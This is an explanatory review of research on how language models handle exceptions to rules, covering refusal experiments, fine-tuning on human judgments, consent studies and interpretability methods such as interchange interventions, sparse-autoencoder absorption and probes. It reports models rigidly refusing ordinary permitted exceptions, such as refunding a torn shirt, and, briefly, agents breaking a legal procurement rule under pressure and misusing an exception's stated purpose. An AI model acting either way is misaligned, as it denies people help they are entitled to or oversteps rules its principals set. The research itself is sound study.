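DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested what models decide to do rather than what they predict other people would allow. They gave 13 models a job, a policy and a case that broke the policy, and asked for a yes-or-no decision. In one scenario, the model works for a shirt company that accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived.

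Each of the ten scenarios had six versions that differed in how serious the violation was. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 303 people in the United States, and each person saw one randomly chosen version of every scenario.

| Policy | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Accept returns only in original condition | The shirt arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Pay no more than $10 for a friend's flour | The flour costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
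| Stop at red lights | Someone has fainted up ahead and no other car is near | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps today only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less | The family has $151 | 79.1% |
| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The models refused almost every time. OpenAI's o1 refused to refund the torn shirt because it wasn't in its original condition. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 versions, Anthropic's Claude models in 58, Meta's Llama models in 55 and Google's Gemini models in 48. People also refused less as the violation got smaller, whereas the models' refusal rates hardly changed. This differs from over-refusal because a refund request doesn't resemble a harmful one.

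The scenarios contain two kinds of exception. In the flour, pizza and food-stamp scenarios, the versions differ only in a number. A graded boundary could handle these easily, because the score can depend directly on the size of the overrun. In other scenarios, the reason for the exception changes. An airline customer with a ticket that can't be changed wants to fly home early to say goodbye to his father, who is leaving for a music festival in one version and for a hospice in another. Changing the ticket would break the policy by the same amount in both versions, so a model has to understand why the hospice matters.

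DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways of making the models more flexible. One was to tell them to reason within an ethical theory, which didn't help much. When told to reason as a consequentialist, judging acts by their outcomes, GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour because overspending might upset the friend. When told to consider a good person's character, it refused because keeping to the limit showed respect and trustworthiness. When told to consider duties, it refused because the friend's instruction created one. GPT-4o gave different reasons under each theory but the same answer, which suggests that the reasons didn't determine the answer.

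The researchers measured the effect of the other two methods by calculating the gap between each model's refusal rate and people's, averaged over the cases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model on people's answers to each scenario, either with the short explanation each person gave or with only the "yes" or "no".

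| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| After training on bare answers, same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| After training on explained answers, same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| After training on explained answers, other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The paper's abstract calls explanations critical, but the table supports that only for GPT-4o. Gemini did slightly better when trained on answers alone. The comparison for GPT-4o is also uneven, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. The answers alone covered four scenarios with 303 examples each, and the answers with explanations covered five scenarios with 50 examples each. Still, the explanations probably helped GPT-4o, since it came closer to people when trained with them, despite having about a sixth as many examples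 per scenario.

The results on scenarios a model wasn't trained on are the most informative. A model tested on its training scenario gets questions from its training again and is compared with the same people whose answers it learned, so it could do well by memory alone. But a copy trained only on the flour scenario also moved closer to people's answers on shirts, airline tickets and red lights, so it had learned something that applied more widely.

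The models were more lenient in roughly the cases where people were, not just lenient in general. The researchers tested this by comparing the models' refusal rates with people's in the correct order of severity and then in every other possible order. The correct order gave the closest match.

A principled exception should generalize this way, but a model could produce much the same results by learning to refuse less whenever the overrun is small or the customer's story is sad, without learning what any of the policies is for. One of the fine-tuned model's explanations for buying the flour, "It's only a penny more", fits this simpler account well. To distinguish the two, researchers would need a case in which a tiny violation defeats the policy's purpose, such as a medicine that is one day too old to be safe.

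### Whether the majority is right

All of these comparisons treat people's answers as the target, and there are several reasons to be careful about that.

Some of the measured distance between models and people is arithmetical and doesn't reflect a flaw in the models. About 60% of people would deliver to the customer 10.01 miles away, and 40.4% would refuse. A model that always delivers agrees with the majority but is still 40.4 points from people's refusal rate. To close the gap, it would have to refuse such customers at random about two times in five, which no pizza chain would want. This doesn't explain the gap in the flour case, where a model that always refuses is 92.3 points from people and one that always buys is only 7.7 points away.

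The yes-or-no format also excludes what is often the sensible choice, such as phoning the friend from the shop. GPT-4o suggested telling the friend about the price, but the scoring counted only its "no".

People may also be too generous with other people's rules. The friend who asked for the flour set the price limit and would surely forgive a cent. The welfare counsellor didn't set the income limit and may have no authority to waive it, and waiving it for one family at $151 is unfair to the next family at $152. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better when an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people. They add that professionals might follow policy more closely than the online participants did, and that people outside the United States might answer differently.

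Models can also be too flexible. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), twelve models acted as a company's purchasing agents, under a legal rule that large orders must go to certified suppliers. Agents that had followed the rule could break it under pressure from simulated colleagues, and they usually justified this openly. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a small model that quoted the narrow purpose of an exception and then used the exception for something else. The models in the fine-tuning study were asked each question only once, so the study doesn't show whether the more lenient ones would also give in to a colleague who kept asking.

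Instead of polling people, Pattison and colleagues wrote cases in which a definite reason defeats each rule, combining five kinds of reason with 19 types of authority, and then counted the models' refusals. Their standard depends on their own view of which reasons are good enough, so people who respect an authority more than the researchers do could reject some of the cases.

### Dogs, parrots and the purpose of a rule

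Another group of experiments seems to contradict the torn-shirt result. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested whether models consider a rule's purpose as well as its wording. One of their rules bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. Another bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent noisy interruptions, and it gives four cases:

| | Goes against the purpose | Doesn't go against the purpose |
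|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the wording** | A customer brings a noisy dog | A customer with a disability brings a well-behaved service dog |
| **Keeps to the wording** | A customer brings a squawking parrot | A customer brings a friend to lunch |

People and models rated how far they agreed that the customer "broke the rule". Across five experiments with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the rule's wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. The average ratings of four smaller models from 2025 were typically correlated at about 0.91 with those of 115 people across many variations of the instructions, and the lowest correlation was 0.78.

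The models might have memorised published versions of these stories, so the researchers wrote new ones after the first four models' training data ended. They expected the same results as before, but people gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, and so did all four models. A model that was only repeating old results would not be expected to change in the same way.

Tests of time pressure gave less consistent results. People who have to answer within four seconds rely more on a rule's purpose, and people who have to wait 15 seconds rely more on its wording. Telling a model that it has four seconds doesn't change how long it computes. The instruction had no effect on the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but it changed those of other models, some in the opposite direction from people. Letting models reason at greater length made little difference for most of them. In a small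 sample of the written reasoning, few passages mentioned the rule's purpose, even though purpose affected the answers.

Models may seem human-like about dogs but rigid about shirts because the two studies asked different questions. Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone broke a rule, while DiSorbo and colleagues asked what the model would do. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, since both studies tested GPT-4o. A waiter can agree that a guide dog breaks the "no dogs" rule and still seat its blind owner. In one of the experiments, Claude 3 Opus said in 89% to 98% of cases that a person who broke only the wording of a rule had broken the rule. A model that makes this judgement and never acts against a policy will turn the guide dog away. It could still share people's concept of breaking a rule and differ from them only in how it acts on that judgement.

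The dog stories also state the purpose of the rule, whereas the shirt company's policy doesn't, so a model has to infer that the company wants to avoid paying for damage that customers caused. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to choose eligible contacts from a database with incomplete records of consent. When its instructions specified a purpose, it left out people whose consent was blank or unconfirmed, and even three whose records said "consented" but gave no date. The paper concludes that the agent could judge such cases correctly all along but acted on that judgement only when given the purpose. Here the purpose made the agent stricter, which suggests that stating a purpose helps a model apply a rule well and doesn't simply relax the rule. A stated purpose isn't always enough, though, since InstructGPT was given the reason for the pool rule and still ignored it.

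The two studies also measure human-likeness differently. One uses a correlation, which is high when a model's ratings rise and fall with people's, even if the model's ratings are always higher. The other uses the gap in refusal rates, which counts a constant difference as an error. Researchers could test how much each difference between the studies matters by giving a model the waiter's job, with and without the reason for the rule, and asking it both questions about the same guide dog.

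### Consent obtained by a lie

A threat defeats the patient's consent in the running example, and a lie can too. But people don't treat all lies alike. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers ran an experiment about a customer who buys an item only to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the item is, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the assistant describes the item correctly but lies about the points.

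People recognized that the lie about the points matters more to this customer than the lie about the item, yet they thought the customer had consented more when the lie was about the points. Under textbook law, one would expect the reverse, because a lie that matters more should do more to invalidate consent. People seem to ask whether the customer agreed to this purchase at all, and to treat the points as a separate matter. In surgery, the lie about the item would be like promising to remove a patient's appendix and taking out her gall bladder instead. The lie about the points would be like removing the appendix, as agreed, after falsely promising that her insurance would pay.

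In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated the experiment with eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered as 202 invented people with different ages, incomes and politics. Every answer came from a fresh session with only one version of the story, so a model couldn't compare the two versions and guess what the researcher was looking for.

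| Average rating from 1 to 7 | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie about the item mattered | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| How much the lie about the points mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| Consent despite the lie about the item | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent despite the lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |

Seven of the eight models rated consent higher when the lie was about the points, as people did, and the eighth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no clear difference. A model that had learned only the textbook rule would have rated consent lower in that case, so the models have probably learned something of how ordinary people think about consent. Another possible explanation is that their training data included descriptions of the original study, which Sommers published in 2020. Using separate sessions kept each model from comparing the two stories, but a model could still have recognised one of them.

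The models also rated consent much lower than people did in both versions, and their ratings differed between the versions by only a third as much. Arbel suggests, but could not test, that developers' later training makes models cautious about consent. The models treated either lie as nearly enough to cancel consent, while people thought a good deal of it remained. An average rating near 2 on a seven-point scale fits an override, in which a lie switches consent off, but it also fits a graded boundary that gives lies a very large weight.

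Arbel found a similar pattern in a separate experiment on carelessness. When judging someone who had skipped a precaution, both people and models gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to how much it cost, but how common it was affected the models' judgments about twice as strongly as people's. Models thus seem better at learning which facts matter to people than how much each one matters. This is a serious limitation for exceptions, because someone who knows that deception counts against consent but misjudges how much will judge only the clear cases correctly.

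### Circumstances that change the verdict

Whether a case is an exception depends on further facts about it. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 115,000 everyday actions and 578,000 circumstances that make them more or less acceptable, with a short reason for each circumstance. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. In some circumstances, one fact changes the effect of another. A campfire is fine, but not in a field of dry grass, because it is likely to burn out of control.

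Language models wrote nearly all of the dataset. GPT-3 supplied the first examples, and the researchers then repeatedly trained a much smaller model on its own best output. Human reviewers accepted 85.9% of a sample of the final circumstances, so roughly one in seven is unsuitable. They accepted 56% of GPT-3's first suggestions and 71% of the final small model's. A large model at that time often failed to produce a good defeater when asked for one. The labels record whether a circumstance makes an act more or less acceptable, but not whether it reverses the verdict, so a fact that slightly excuses an act gets the same label as one that makes it entirely permissible.

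*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measures how much added circumstances change a model's choices. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the model can either kill the gang's leader, which is the only way to save them, or refuse. Sauter and Schirmer changed the description by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the model's own "family". They asked 22 models about each version 60 times to estimate how often a model would choose to break the rule.

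With the original descriptions, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Changing the description made nearly all of them more willing to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. Making the victims family members moved people most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and explicit benefits (8.3), but explicit benefits had the largest effect on most of the models.

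A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change its verdict where they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, but the correlation between its shifts and theirs was at most 0.50. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35% but had a correlation of 0.61 for vivid suffering. These correlations are rough, since they rest on at most 20 dilemmas, but they suggest that we can't infer much about how a model handles exceptions from its default verdicts.

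It is debatable whether these shifts are exceptions. The hostages face the same danger whether or not somebody describes their screams, and most readers would already have assumed that killing the leader saves lives, so someone who had thought the case through at the start would have little reason to change their answer. Family ties are different, since many people think we owe more to relatives than to strangers, although others would call that bias. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model should be to such details, suggesting that a legal system might need to ignore them and a personal assistant might need to respond to them.

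They also found a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B that separates the changed versions of the dilemmas from the originals. Adding it to the model's activations increased the effect of the circumstances, and subtracting it reduced or reversed the effect. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points. However, when calculating the direction, they gave the most weight to dilemmas where the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. The direction may therefore represent a general leaning towards the rule-breaking answer, and not the particular reason for breaking the rule.

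Sauter and Schirmer found that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept to rules more and reacted less to circumstances than their predecessors, while recent open models such as Llama and DeepSeek reacted more. The newest models in the torn-shirt study date from 2025, so the study can't show how models from late 2026 would treat the customer.

### Noticing that something matters

A relevant detail such as a torn shirt is hard to overlook in a five-sentence story. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests spare the model the task of picking out the morally relevant details, because they leave out irrelevant ones and use words such as "steal" that already signal a moral problem. Outside a test, an account might not say that the patient was threatened, and might mention only that her husband stood by the bed holding her passport.

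In the first experiment, six models and members of the public responded to 12 dilemmas from earlier studies, and other people compared the answers in pairs. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better than the public at identifying what mattered morally, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 new stories with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model did worse than the public on these stories, and none of the six did better. The models were still about as good as people at explaining why the features they had found were important.

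This comparison put the models at some disadvantage, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story. The ratings may also have been an imprecise measure of quality. In the second experiment, the raters didn't consider professional philosophers' answers better than the public's.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of newer models. Philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each of several hundred dilemmas should cover. An earlier study, which Lazar co-wrote, scored models' ordinary answers against these lists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write such lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4's lists covered 88.0% of the philosophers' points and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89.0%, compared with 68.2% and 70.9% for their ordinary answers.

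Listing points may be too easy to be a good test, since the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B also covered 81.2%. But the difference between the lists and the ordinary answers matters for exceptions, because a model may list a consideration when asked for everything relevant and still omit it when someone simply asks what to do. The philosophers' dilemmas were also recognisable as dilemmas from the start, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would pick out the passport in an ordinary account of a hospital visit.

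## How to tell from a model's internals whether an exception is stored separately

A model may correctly judge, because of the passport, that the surgeon wronged the patient, but we can't tell from that verdict how the model stores the exception for coercion. Even correct verdicts for every combination of the facts may not be enough to determine this.

Suppose a network gives a case 2 points if a surgeon cut a woman, subtracts 1 if she said yes, and adds 1 if someone threatened her. It classifies the cut as wronging her if the total is above 1.5.

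| Cut | Said yes | Threatened | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 2 | Wronged |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Not wronged |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | Wronged |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | Wronged |
| No | No | No | 0 | Not wronged |
| No | Yes | No | −1 | Not wronged |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | Not wronged |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | Not wronged |

The network gets all eight verdicts right using only three weights and a cut-off, with no separate exception. Each verdict is only about whether the cut was wrongful, since a threat is wrong in other ways. The weights in the discussion of particularism (1, −2 and 2, with a cut-off of 0) matched the three main cases, but they would give a verdict of wrongful cutting whenever someone threatened the woman, even if nobody cut her.

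An override could produce the same eight verdicts. The cut would again score 2, and a valid "yes" would subtract 1. A threat would stop the "yes" from counting but have no points of its own.

### Whether the effects add or interact

The two networks differ in what a threat does to the score. In the weighted sum it always adds 1, so the willing patient goes from 1 to 2 and a patient who refused goes from 2 to 3. Under the override, the willing patient also goes from 1 to 2, but the patient who refused stays at 2, because she gave no consent for the threat to cancel. Statisticians say that two facts interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For cases in which the surgeon cuts, we can measure the interaction like this:

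interaction = (score with yes and threat − score with yes) − (score with threat − score with neither)

The weighted sum gives (2 − 1) − (3 − 2) = 0, and the override gives (2 − 1) − (2 − 2) = 1.

This works only on the score before the cut-off. In both networks, a threat changes the final verdict only if the woman said yes, so the verdicts would show an interaction even for the weighted sum.

Probabilities can mislead in the same way, because they flatten out near 0% and 100%. Suppose the network multiplies the distance from the cut-off by 4 and uses the result as the log-odds of "wronged", which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "wronged" to the probability of "not wronged". In the weighted sum, a threat would then raise the probability of "wronged" from 12% to 88% for the willing patient, but only from 88% to 99.8% for the patient who refused. Both increases are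 4 in log-odds, so researchers should compare log-odds instead of probabilities.

If a model outputs only verdicts, researchers can distinguish a weighted sum from an override by testing acts near the cut-off. Suppose brushing past a woman in a crowded lift scores 1, which is too low to count as wrong. Adding that her husband threatened her that morning raises the weighted sum to 2, and the network then classifies the stranger's act as wrong. With an override, the threat doesn't change the verdict. The weighted sum gives the wrong verdict here, even though it was right about all eight combinations in the table.

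The test requires matched cases, which are versions of one story that differ in a single fact at a time. The surgeon, the arm and the length of the text should stay the same, because changes in them may also affect the score. One version must describe a case that is rare in ordinary text, in which a woman refuses despite a threat and the surgeon cuts her anyway. A model may reasonably rate that case as worse than a plain refusal, which would raise its score a little even under an override. We should therefore look for a difference between the two effects rather than expect one to be exactly zero.

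An interaction is evidence against a plain sum, but a case memory could also produce one because it can attach any score to any combination of facts. Repeating the test with other acts helps to distinguish a case memory from an override. If the model has an override for consent, a threat should also interact with a "yes" to lending a car or letting a stranger into the house. A case memory would produce the interaction only for acts similar to those it has stored.

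### Swapping one value between cases

Matched cases show how a model's score behaves, but not which internal value is responsible. To find that out, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source, copy one internal value from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that these swaps use only values that actual inputs produce. Setting a value to zero instead may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own.

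Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used swaps to choose between explanations that predict the same answers. They told Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to say "yes" only if an item's price lay between two amounts, and it was right 85% of the time. They considered four possible methods, each of which would solve the task perfectly. Two check the price against the limits, one compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the range, and one treats the range as a single unit.

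In the base case, the range is $3 to $8 and the item costs $2, so the answer is "no" because the price is too low. In the source case, the range is $2 to $7 and the item costs $9, so the answer is "no" because the price is too high. If the model stores whether the price is above the lower limit, copying that value from the source case into the base case should change the answer to "yes", even though both original answers were "no", because the price now counts as above the lower limit and $2 is below $8.

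Researchers score such an account by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the account predicts. The two accounts with limit checks scored about 0.85, as high as the model's own accuracy, while the other two peaked at about 0.72. Swaps along random directions scored about 0.50 for the accounts with limit checks and 0.60 for the others, so the first two beat their baseline by about 0.35 and the other two by at most about 0.12.

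The same kind of swap could test whether a model has an internal value for consent. In the base case, a surgeon cuts a willing patient. In the source case, a patient refuses and the surgeon leaves her alone. Neither patient is wronged, but if we copy the value for consent from the source to the base, the model should output that the surgeon wronged his patient. A case memory has no general value for consent to copy, so the swap should not produce that output.

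A weighted sum would also pass this test, because it has a term for consent. To distinguish it from an override, researchers could copy the value for a threat into the case where the surgeon cut a patient who had refused. The weighted sum would rise from 2 to 3, while the override would stay at 2.

The closest existing experiment concerns the word "not". In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied inferences such as the one from "she danced" to "she moved". Adding "not" reverses the inference, so "she did not move" implies "she did not dance". A simple way to solve these problems is to work out how the two words are related, then reverse the relation if the sentence contains "not". This resembles an override, with "not" as the separate signal.

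Their dataset had 2,678 pairs of sentences that differed in one word, and 1,202 of the pairs contained "not". BERT, an early language model trained on ordinary inference problems, got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, because it ignored the "not". After further training on some of the pairs with "not", it got 90.0% right on others whose word pairs it had never seen negated. Memorizing individual word pairs can't explain that, and neither can simply adding the word relation and the "not", for the reason Dancy's drug example showed.

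Geiger and colleagues still considered this weak evidence about the model's internals, because no formal result links success on new cases to a particular internal structure. They then used swaps and found that, on large subsets of the data, the model stored the word relation and used it as the simple method would. A network can therefore learn something like an override. But "not" is one short word with a fixed effect, while coercion takes many forms, so we can't infer from this whether models treat consent the same way.

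*PLOT* (2026) says that a high swap score supports an account on the tested pairs but doesn't by itself establish the account. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) says that the score is based only on the final output and doesn't test the account's variables or mechanism.

A more serious problem for exceptions is that the score is an average. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that it doesn't show which inputs an account fails on. If consent changed the outcome in only 5% of the tested swaps, an account that left out consent could still score 95%. Researchers who study exceptions should therefore report the score for exceptional cases separately.

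Researchers also have to find the right internal value before they can swap it, and the search can be very flexible. Wu and colleagues trained a table of 16.8 million numbers to find the directions that gave the best score. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks whether tests of this kind are enough. A search over many possible locations can by chance find one that gives the predicted outputs, so a convincing result should also hold on stories and acts that the search didn't use.

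### Exceptions that come from the tool

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for a stored exception, because they split an activation into features that people can inspect. But feature absorption in a sparse autoencoder can make the model appear to have an exception that it doesn't have.

Suppose a network represents surgery by adding two directions at right angles, one for injury and one for medical treatment, each with strength 1. It represents a mugging with only the injury direction. A faithful dictionary would have one feature for each direction, and surgery would activate both.

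However, training penalises active features, so the dictionary can lower the penalty by pointing the treatment feature halfway between the two directions. That feature can then rebuild the activation for surgery by itself. The injury feature must stay inactive, or the rebuilt activation would contain too much injury. The result is just as accurate, with one active feature instead of two. If training penalises the total strength of the features instead of their number, the penalty falls from 1 + 1 = 2 to √2, or about 1.41. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that both kinds of penalty favour absorption when the accuracy is the same.

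The dictionary now has one feature for "injury, except in surgery" and another for "surgery, including the injury", but the model itself represents the surgeon's cut and the mugger's cut as injuries in the same way.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first showed the effect on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with a more common one, the dictionary's entry for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present.

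They then studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, as it named the first letter of words. One dictionary had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", but it didn't activate on "short". A feature for the word "short" activated instead. It pointed about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction but activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much.

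To check that the model was using the "starts with S" component of the feature for "short", Chanin and colleagues switched the feature off. This affected the model's choice of letter far more than switching off any other feature. When they removed the component first, switching off the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore still used the fact that "short" starts with S and never treated the word as an exception. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem.

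Their measure depended on switching features off, which worked only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because later layers have already moved the information about the letter elsewhere. It also missed cases in which the general feature became weaker without going silent. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, therefore measure absorption differently. They train a probe to find the direction for a first letter, and look for words that the probe classifies correctly but whose main features supply too little of that direction. If other features make up a large enough share of it, the score for the word is:

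absorption = A / (A + M)

Here M is the amount of the direction that the main features supply, and A is the amount supplied by the other features. If the main features supply 2 units and the others supply 6, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. All other words score 0, and the final score is the average over all words. By this measure, larger dictionaries had more absorption in every design, though only slightly more in Matryoshka.

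A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several nested dictionaries. The smallest has to rebuild the activations alone, so its features must stay general, and the larger ones add detail. Jin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B and measured an absorption rate of 0.19 for a standard design and 0.04 for the Matryoshka design, which rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) write in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that the nested features can still be redundant or hard to interpret, and may differ from one training run to the next.

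*C2R* counters absorption with a penalty computed over a batch of examples. For two features with similar directions, it takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared activations across the batch, then adds the two results. Suppose a batch contains 25 injuries, 9 of them from surgery. With separate features for injury and treatment, the total is √25 + √9 = 8. With absorption, the injury feature is active in only 16 cases and the surgery feature has strength √2 in 9 cases, so the total is √16 + √18, or about 8.24, and the penalty is larger. The method lowered the absorption rate to 0.07 without making the rebuilt activations less accurate. An older method that only discourages similar directions reached 0.08, so the improvement over it is small and may be due to chance.

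Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced a random 30% of the words in the training text with dots, so that general and specific features occurred together less predictably. At the sparsest setting on Gemma-2-2B, this raised a score for avoiding absorption from 90.8 to 94.6 out of 100, but at a less sparse setting the score fell from 99.0 to 97.3. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that leaves out "Lily". Instead of masking words, it trains a dictionary to learn general and specific features as a hierarchy.

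All of the measured absorption rates come from features for a word's first letter, where the right answer is easy to check. They can't be used to estimate how often a dictionary's surgery feature would absorb its injury feature. If the injury feature doesn't activate when a surgeon cuts a patient, researchers should check whether the model's activation still has a component in the injury direction, and whether removing that component changes the model's verdict.

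### What a probe can miss or invent

That check needs a probe to find the injury direction, but a probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If the sentences about willing patients come from hospital leaflets and the others come from crime reports, a probe for consent may learn to detect hospitals or the style of the leaflets. One test in *SAEBench* deliberately creates this fault by starting with a probe that has learned a person's gender along with their profession. Probes for moral concepts such as harm and fairness can have the same fault, as can probes for refusal when the harmful and harmless requests differ in wording.

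A matched set of examples reduces this risk because the hospital and the wording stay the same while consent changes. Researchers can also train the probe on examples about surgery and test it on examples about lending a car.

Even a probe with no such fault can find a concept that the network never computes. Suppose the network stores only whether the patient said yes and whether someone threatened her, each as 0 or 1. A probe can subtract the second number from the first and report valid consent whenever the result is above 0.5:

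| Said yes | Threatened | Result | Probe's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No valid consent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Valid consent |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | No valid consent |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No valid consent |

The probe is right every time, but it combines the information itself. A researcher who treated its success as evidence of an internal signal for valid consent would wrongly conclude that the network uses an override. The weighted sum from the start of this section would pass the same test.

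A network may also contain information that it doesn't use, which is why Geiger and colleagues ran their swaps even after probes had found the word relation in BERT's activations. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied how features change after pruning, which removes some of a network's weights so that it needs fewer resources to run. They describe a failure in which a feature still activates on the right inputs but no longer influences the output.

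### A checklist for the three arrangements

No single test distinguishes all three arrangements. The table lists results that would support each one, assuming researchers use matched cases and check for absorption.

| Test | Graded boundary | Override | Case memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a threat and measure the log-odds | They change equally with and without a "yes" | They change much more with a "yes", even for unfamiliar acts | The change depends on which stored cases are similar |
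| Copy the value for consent from a different kind of act | The score shifts by a fixed amount | The verdict changes unless there is also a threat | Nothing consistent happens |
| Look for injury in the activations for ordinary surgery | Injury may be present as one term in the score | Injury is present and affects the verdict once the consent signal is off | Injury may be present, but the stored verdict doesn't depend on it |
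| Switch off the parts that seem to carry the exception | Cases near the cut-off change first | All the exceptions based on consent fail together, and assaults stay wrong | Only one case or a few similar ones change |

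## How harm and other moral concepts are laid out inside language models

One test on that checklist looks for a representation of injury in a model's activations while it reads about ordinary surgery. The test is informative only if the model represents injury separately from moral importance in general. If the model has a single signal for anything morally charged, that signal could be responding to the cut, the patient's consent or the surgeon's duty of care, so we would learn little about the exception by finding it.

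### One moral signal or several

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for separate signals for different moral concerns in three small open models from the research institute Ai2. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into six "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Harm falls under care, as its opposite. For each foundation, the study used 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. A probe was trained on 32 of the pairs and tested on the other eight.

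Each probe yields a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they have in common. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The study distinguishes three possible outcomes:

- Collapse: the six directions nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1. The model registers that a sentence is about morality but not which concern is involved.
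- Isolation: the directions are at right angles, with cosines close to 0, and the concerns have nothing in common.
- Integration: the directions are distinct but have a common part, so the cosines are somewhere in between.

The moral concepts were integrated, meaning that their directions partly overlapped. In the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine between two moral directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Six probes for non-moral properties of sentences, such as tense, topic and grammatical correctness, had a mean cosine of 0.013, so their directions were nearly at right angles.

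These numbers depend heavily on the neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral properties with a single shared set of 40 neutral statements, the mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for morality, because every direction then included whatever set those 40 statements apart. The moral probes did not have this problem because each moral sentence was paired with its own neutral sentence.

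The common part may still not be specifically moral, because moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones and the study did not compare them with emotional but morally neutral concepts. For example, it is distressing to read about a dog dying of an illness or being kicked to death, but only the kicking is a wrong.

The directions are also imprecise, because there were only 32 training pairs per concept and each activation has more than 2,000 numbers. The probes reached 100% accuracy, but on only 16 test sentences, so their true accuracy could be as low as 79%. A larger model with 7 billion parameters gave similar cosines, between 0.19 and 0.24. All three models had comparable training data, so models trained on other text might differ.

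Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 larger models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and left out the liberty foundation. For each foundation, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for the other foundations or for breaches of social convention. Subtracting the other foundations removes whatever they all share, so the method can show that the foundations differ but is less suited to finding a common moral signal.

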